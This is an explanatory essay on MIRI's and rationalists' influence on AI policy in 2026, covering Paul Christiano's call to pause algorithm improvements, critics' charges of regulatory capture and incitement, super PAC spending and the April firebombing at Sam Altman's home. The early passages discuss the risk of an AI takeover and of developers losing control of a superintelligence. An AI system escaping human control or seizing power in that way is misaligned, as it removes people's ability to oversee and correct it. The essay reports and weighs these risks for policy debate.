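Paul Christiano is a useful test of whether agreement with MIRI shows influence, because few people's support would help MIRI more. He led alignment work at OpenAI, where he helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, and later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He now runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) ranks him among the most respected researchers in the field.

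On November 16 Christiano called for companies to stop improving their training algorithms for now. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked him how likely an AI takeover was within a year. He said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slowed down. He was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI's board.

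His argument starts with the risk of theft. A company might build a very powerful AI, find that it cannot control the system and decide to wait. If its security is weak, China or someone else can steal the system, or the methods for building it, and carry on. The company would then have to choose between racing with a system it doesn't trust and losing to the thief. Each improvement in the algorithms before the company fixes its security makes this choice worse.

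According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to steal most of their work on algorithms. He thought that fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve. He admitted that few people shared his view, but thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on it.

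MIRI also wants development to stop, but the resemblance is weaker than it looks:

| | Christiano | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Who should stop | Frontier AI companies | Every country, under a treaty |
| What should stop | Improvements to training algorithms | Large training runs and dangerous research |
| Main reason | Thieves could take the results | Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence |
| How long | Possibly 6–12 months | Probably decades |

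If the companies fixed their security by the end of 2027, Christiano's argument from theft would no longer apply, while MIRI's argument would be as strong as before. Christiano also worries about alignment. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he expects a slowdown will probably be necessary at some point. But he hopes AI systems will help solve the problem while they are rapidly improving, which is the plan that Yudkowsky said should make any sensible person panic.

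Christiano attributed his change of mind to METR's report and to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. That evidence did not come from MIRI either. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing. If he owes some of that picture to rationalist writers, he acquired it long before the TIME article or the book.

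The campaign could still have helped by making it easier for Christiano to speak, even if that is not among his reasons. In 2022, a board member of a leading AI company would have seemed unhinged for saying publicly that AI might overthrow the government within a year. By November 2026, a bestseller, several resignations and a Senate hearing had made such talk familiar. Christiano might have said it anyway, since he has seldom avoided the subject. Asking less prominent researchers whether they speak more freely than in 2023, and why, would be more informative.

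### Who sets the research agenda

MIRI hardly tries to direct alignment research any more, though it still supports what it calls "a small amount" of it. Its 2026 budget includes $2.3 million for research, but most of that pays for work on how governments could halt AI. A recent MIRI memo collects statements by Chinese officials that suggest they would be willing to negotiate. The memo could be useful to a congressional aide, but not to someone at Anthropic deciding which experiment to run next.

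Other groups are hiring. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year and to train at least 20 fellows annually. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two outside groups to investigate the Hugging Face attack. New researchers learn which problems are important largely from the groups that hire and train them, and MIRI is now seldom one of those groups.

MIRI has a better chance of shaping research on how to enforce a pause. Its technical governance team was studying how to monitor chips and verify a halt when few people expected governments to want either. Jurkovic now wants technical people outside the companies to lay the foundations for a pause by measuring AI progress, the automation of research and the use of computing power. FAR.AI is starting a team to work on ways to check developers' safety claims. If these projects adopt MIRI's designs, MIRI will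 regain some influence over what professionals work on, though in a different subject from the one where it lost influence. So far, the overlap shows only that several groups see the same need.

Individual rationalists may also have more say than their institute does, because they help decide where money goes. A grant can change what a researcher works on even if the researcher disagrees with the person funding it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, writes that people now trust him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" to causes he believes in. He doesn't say how much, or what share goes to research.

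## Opposition from the right, the left and the industry

By 2026, people who warned of extinction from AI faced opposition from the right, the left and the industry, groups that otherwise agreed on little. Advisers to President Trump and some conservative writers said the warnings helped Anthropic or China. Scholars on the left said the warnings distracted politicians from harm to workers. After an attack on Sam Altman's home, people in government and the AI industry blamed those who gave the warnings for violence. Many of these critics were thinking more of Anthropic, Sanders or effective altruists than of MIRI, so their criticism is a poor measure of MIRI's influence.

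### Whether the warnings serve Anthropic

Regulatory capture happens when companies bend regulation to their own advantage, for instance by getting a government to require tests that only rich companies can afford. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor and then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, found the attack "perplexing" because the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

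Sacks later left that post but kept making the charge, repeating it in August (Fortune, 2026). After Coxon's resignation in September, Sacks told CBS News "I think this is becoming a panic". *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that he also suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation. In a November column for The Blaze, *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, Wilcox (2026) described Anthropic's stock market launch as the culmination of a long campaign to amplify fear and rig the rules. He complained that the company had cast suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and which compete with its own.

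*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at big AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Alexander adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can still support a rule that happens to keep competitors out, so legislators have to judge each of Anthropic's proposals by its effects.

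The charge fits MIRI much less, because a worldwide halt would stop Anthropic from training its next model. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing systems, which might protect today's leading companies from newcomers. But investors who valued Anthropic at roughly $1.5 trillion were presumably paying for growth that the treaty would prevent. Yudkowsky also doesn't admire the company. In his essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he compares the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic to Elon Musk and says none of them would be running an AI company if anyone could talk them out of their optimism.

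Critics do not always make this distinction. Sacks and Wilcox named Anthropic when they complained about capture, but Sacks has also blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that political groups backed by the industry accuse the AI safety community of promoting rules that favour Anthropic. They have some grounds for connecting the two, since Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic. But Fortune (2025) quotes Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, as replying that the field is nothing like a single machine. Even Nirit Weiss-Blatt, one of its fiercest critics, maps it as hundreds of separate entities. Kokotajlo told the Inquirer that safety advocates were not raising the alarm to help the companies, though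 he worried that many were "too cozy" with them.

Campaigners can also help a company without meaning to. Economists call such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", because both groups gained from American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. If MIRI frightened legislators into requiring licences that only the largest developers could afford, Anthropic would benefit from a campaign intended to stop it. Congress has not passed such a law, so this harm is still hypothetical at the federal level.

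*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that when company heads called for a slowdown in September, Sacks replied that they did not need Washington's permission to slow down. This is a fair challenge to a company that calls for a slowdown while training larger models, but it does not answer Yudkowsky, who thinks one company stopping would achieve almost nothing. He writes that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, the company would replace him, and that if one AI company failed, its rivals would buy the chips.

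### Whether the warnings help China

Sanders drew most of the criticism about China because he had invited two Chinese scientists to his forum in the spring. According to Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Fox News said he was facing scrutiny for "cozying up" to Chinese officials, and a Washington Post editorial called his hopes for cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

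Xue Lan, one of the guests, had argued at the forum that the two countries could compete and still work together on safety, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". The administration did not reject this idea entirely. The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House and the Chinese government were considering adding AI to the agenda of the coming summit between Trump and Xi. In September, the two governments began a dialogue on AI.

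The objection about losing to China is stronger against the Sanders–Casar bill than against MIRI's treaty, because only the treaty would bind China from the start. A critic of the treaty has to argue that China would refuse to sign or would cheat. China might do either, but that wouldn't mean MIRI wants America to lose.

### The criticism from the left

In May 2026 Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute devoted an episode of their podcast, *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, to Sanders's forum. Their guest was Nathalie Maréchal, who works on technology policy at Northeastern University and spoke in a personal capacity. In the episode, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (Bender and Hanna, 2026), Maréchal describes Sanders's "descent into doomerism" and regrets that a lifelong advocate for workers has accepted what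 she considers nonsense.

The three think superintelligence is imaginary. Bender describes an AI agent as a "synthetic text extruding" machine that someone has connected to other software. All three also object that the story obscures who is responsible. Maréchal points out that when people discuss nuclear weapons, nobody imagines the bombs making decisions, whereas talk of runaway AI places the danger in the machine and draws attention away from the people who build and sell it. She also thinks Sanders is repeating a sales pitch in which Silicon Valley claims its products can replace human labour and presents this as wonderful, terrifying and impossible to stop.

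The complaint about exaggeration is the strongest, because a company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world is also advertising it. But the campaigners think governments can and should stop it, and no company would choose that as a marketing message. The complaint about responsibility is weaker, since Sanders told the forum that the richest people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". Bender herself conceded that such talk sounds as though it holds the companies to account.

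Some of their other arguments do not hold up. Maréchal appeals to an "overwhelming scientific consensus" against the danger, which is hard to reconcile with the survey Alexander cites. Bender says nuclear treaties work because governments make promises about their own conduct, whereas an AI treaty would concern private companies. But governments already make treaties that restrict companies, such as the Montreal Protocol, under which they agreed to stop the production of chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

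Their main practical worry is that concern about extinction has displaced Sanders's work on present harms. Hanna was frustrated that he mentioned data centres and labour only in asides. Yet his opening remarks covered lost jobs, lonely teenagers, privacy and elections, according to Pekingnology's transcript. A few weeks earlier, Maréchal had attended his press conference with union leaders and thought it was mostly right. His bills also suggest that he was working on both extinction and present harms. Even after Yudkowsky and Soares briefed him, he proposed the data centre moratorium and the tax on AI companies' stock before the ban on superintelligence.

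Yudkowsky describes a case in which the two causes may have combined. People working on a national ban on new data centres, to last until there were sensible regulations, asked his opinion. He replied that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country. They later added a provision against exporting GPUs to countries without similar regulations, and he was amazed that his words "plausibly had any effect". He does not name the people involved, but the description fits the moratorium that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced.

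If he is right, he helped change the text of a bill, which would be better evidence of influence than any endorsement of his book. So far the claim rests on his own account. Many people in Washington want to restrict chip exports, but usually to hold back China, and a rule that depends on the buyer's own regulations fits his reasoning better than theirs.

Sanders is only one senator, and an unusual one. There is little sign that extinction has displaced other issues in Congress as a whole, because Congress has done so little about it. Even during the alarm of September, Speaker Johnson was planning a vote on a data centre bill. Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI & Digital Policy, described a different problem to the Inquirer. She thinks money from the rival camps has polarized the field, so that policymakers either embrace "AI safety" or resist it, and AI's effects on civil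 rights get too little attention. Her complaint is harder to dismiss because a politician can neglect civil rights without spending any time on extinction.

Maréchal, who is well connected in Washington, also tried to find out who had persuaded Sanders, but nobody could tell her more than that at some point he had become convinced. She could not trace his change of emphasis to MIRI, though as a critic she had every reason to name whoever was responsible.

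### The industry's political money

Super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on American elections, are a more concrete measure of opposition. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Leading the Future started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and the company's investors. A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation and received $1 million from Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that the industry's groups wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed for them.

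The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost in June. He said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis.

Leading the Future began before the book came out, and Bores's defeat came almost three months before Sanders and Casar announced their ban. The industry was therefore willing to spend heavily against ordinary regulation before any senator had proposed something more extreme. This counts against the claim that campaigners for a halt turned opponents against moderate bills, at least in the most expensive case. It also makes the spending weak evidence of Yudkowsky's influence.

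The super PACs then changed tactics. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by late October, mostly in safe seats, and its network still had $34 million in reserve. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, as did the South Carolina candidate they had supported most heavily. Public First, hardly a neutral judge, called this a "crushing blow" to the industry's efforts, but Republicans could have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

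An opponent's change of course is better evidence of influence than its complaints, but observers told Sledge that the super PACs had retreated because the public was angry about data centres and jobs. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen added that people resented systems whose makers say they might "maybe kill us all", so fear of extinction may have played a small part.

Spending on the other side has also become more partisan. Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that in October Tomorrow Together, a Democratic group that favours AI regulation, announced $2.5 million of advertising against two Republican senators, Jon Husted and Roger Marshall. If regulation becomes a Democratic cause, campaigners will find it harder to win the Republican votes that a treaty would need in the Senate.

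### Violence and the blame for it

At about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's San Francisco property and set fire to the top of a gate. The FBI affidavit in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw it, then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police found kerosene and a document on him. In the document, he apparently discussed "our impending extinction", listed names and addresses of AI executives and investors, and wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman.

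Nobody was hurt. The Associated Press (2026) reported in May that Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson. His lawyer said he had a history of autism and mental illness and that prosecutors had turned a vandalism case into an attempted murder case, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. Someone fired a gun at Altman's home two days after the firebombing, but authorities attributed only the firebombing to hatred of AI, according to Fortune.

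Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" should look seriously at what they had "helped incite", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane also blamed their rhetoric. In Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Weiss-Blatt named Yudkowsky and said nobody should be surprised "when someone is driven to extreme action" by hearing that extinction is imminent. She also cited a case from November 2025, when OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a founder of the protest group Stop AI, had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. Five months later he was still missing.

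A Substack account in Moreno-Gama's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so there is some evidence for the link to rationalist writing. But posting about the book doesn't mean he acted because of it, and he could have heard about the risk of extinction from Altman. People have also used violence over AI for other reasons. Days before the firebombing, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre, and the shooter left a note reading "No data centers".

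The groups Moreno-Gama had approached had not encouraged him. He had posted 34 messages on the server of PauseAI, which campaigns legally for a halt. When he wrote in December that it was "time to actually act", a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned, according to The Decoder (2026). Stop AI says he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned from its forum, and left when told it would. It also says it removed Kirchner in 2025. The Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" on the day it happened.

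Yudkowsky replied at length, repeating the distinction he drew in 2023 between lawful and unlawful force. He argues that an attack on one executive or company cannot prevent extinction, because other people would carry on the work and the public would turn against the cause. Some readers wondered why he dwelt on whether violence works. Mowshowitz explains in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that nearly everyone already agrees violence is immoral, so the claim that it is useless is the one that needs an argument.

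The argument is sound, but it will not reach everyone who hears that humanity is about to die. Agustín Covarrubias, who helps run Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, thought it unfair to blame the AI safety community. But he accepted that people can mistake arguments about such high stakes for a reason to commit extreme acts, and he wanted the community to work continually to prevent radicalization. This seems right, and it applies to AI companies too, since their leaders describe the same danger.

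The attack also took time from peaceful campaigners. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American organization, flew to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, but when she landed, journalists wanted to talk about a man she had never worked with.

### From Sanders to Bannon

The campaign against unrestrained AI also has unusually varied supporters. Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Sanders all endorsed a declaration calling for human control of AI and accountability for companies, as did labour unions and a conservative think tank. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute could not think of another issue that united the four men. Beck founded The Blaze, which published Wilcox's column, so conservatives disagree about AI even within one outlet.

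The breadth of this coalition makes it harder to call the cause a front for Anthropic or the Democratic Party, but it is weaker evidence of rationalist influence. The Future of Life Institute, which did not originate in the rationalist movement, organized both the declaration and the September assembly in Washington where Bannon and Sanders appeared. The Inquirer notes that the new allies do not necessarily share the movement's worst fears. Janssen reports that Sanders devoted much of his speech at the assembly to oligarchy and told AI executives to stop pouring money into super PACs.

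People can even oppose AI companies because they find the extinction argument absurd. The computer scientist Cal Newport still considers superintelligence a fairy tale, but he now wants the government to intervene against the leading companies because Anthropic employees seemed willing to risk a catastrophe for a futuristic vision.

The coalition's political diversity has not spread to voters either. Liberals have become much more worried about extinction since 2023, and conservatives have not. Bannon has endorsed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and appeared at a conference with Sanders, but the Sanders–Casar bill had no Republican backer when its sponsors announced it. A Republican senator who backed it would take a bigger political risk than Bannon has.
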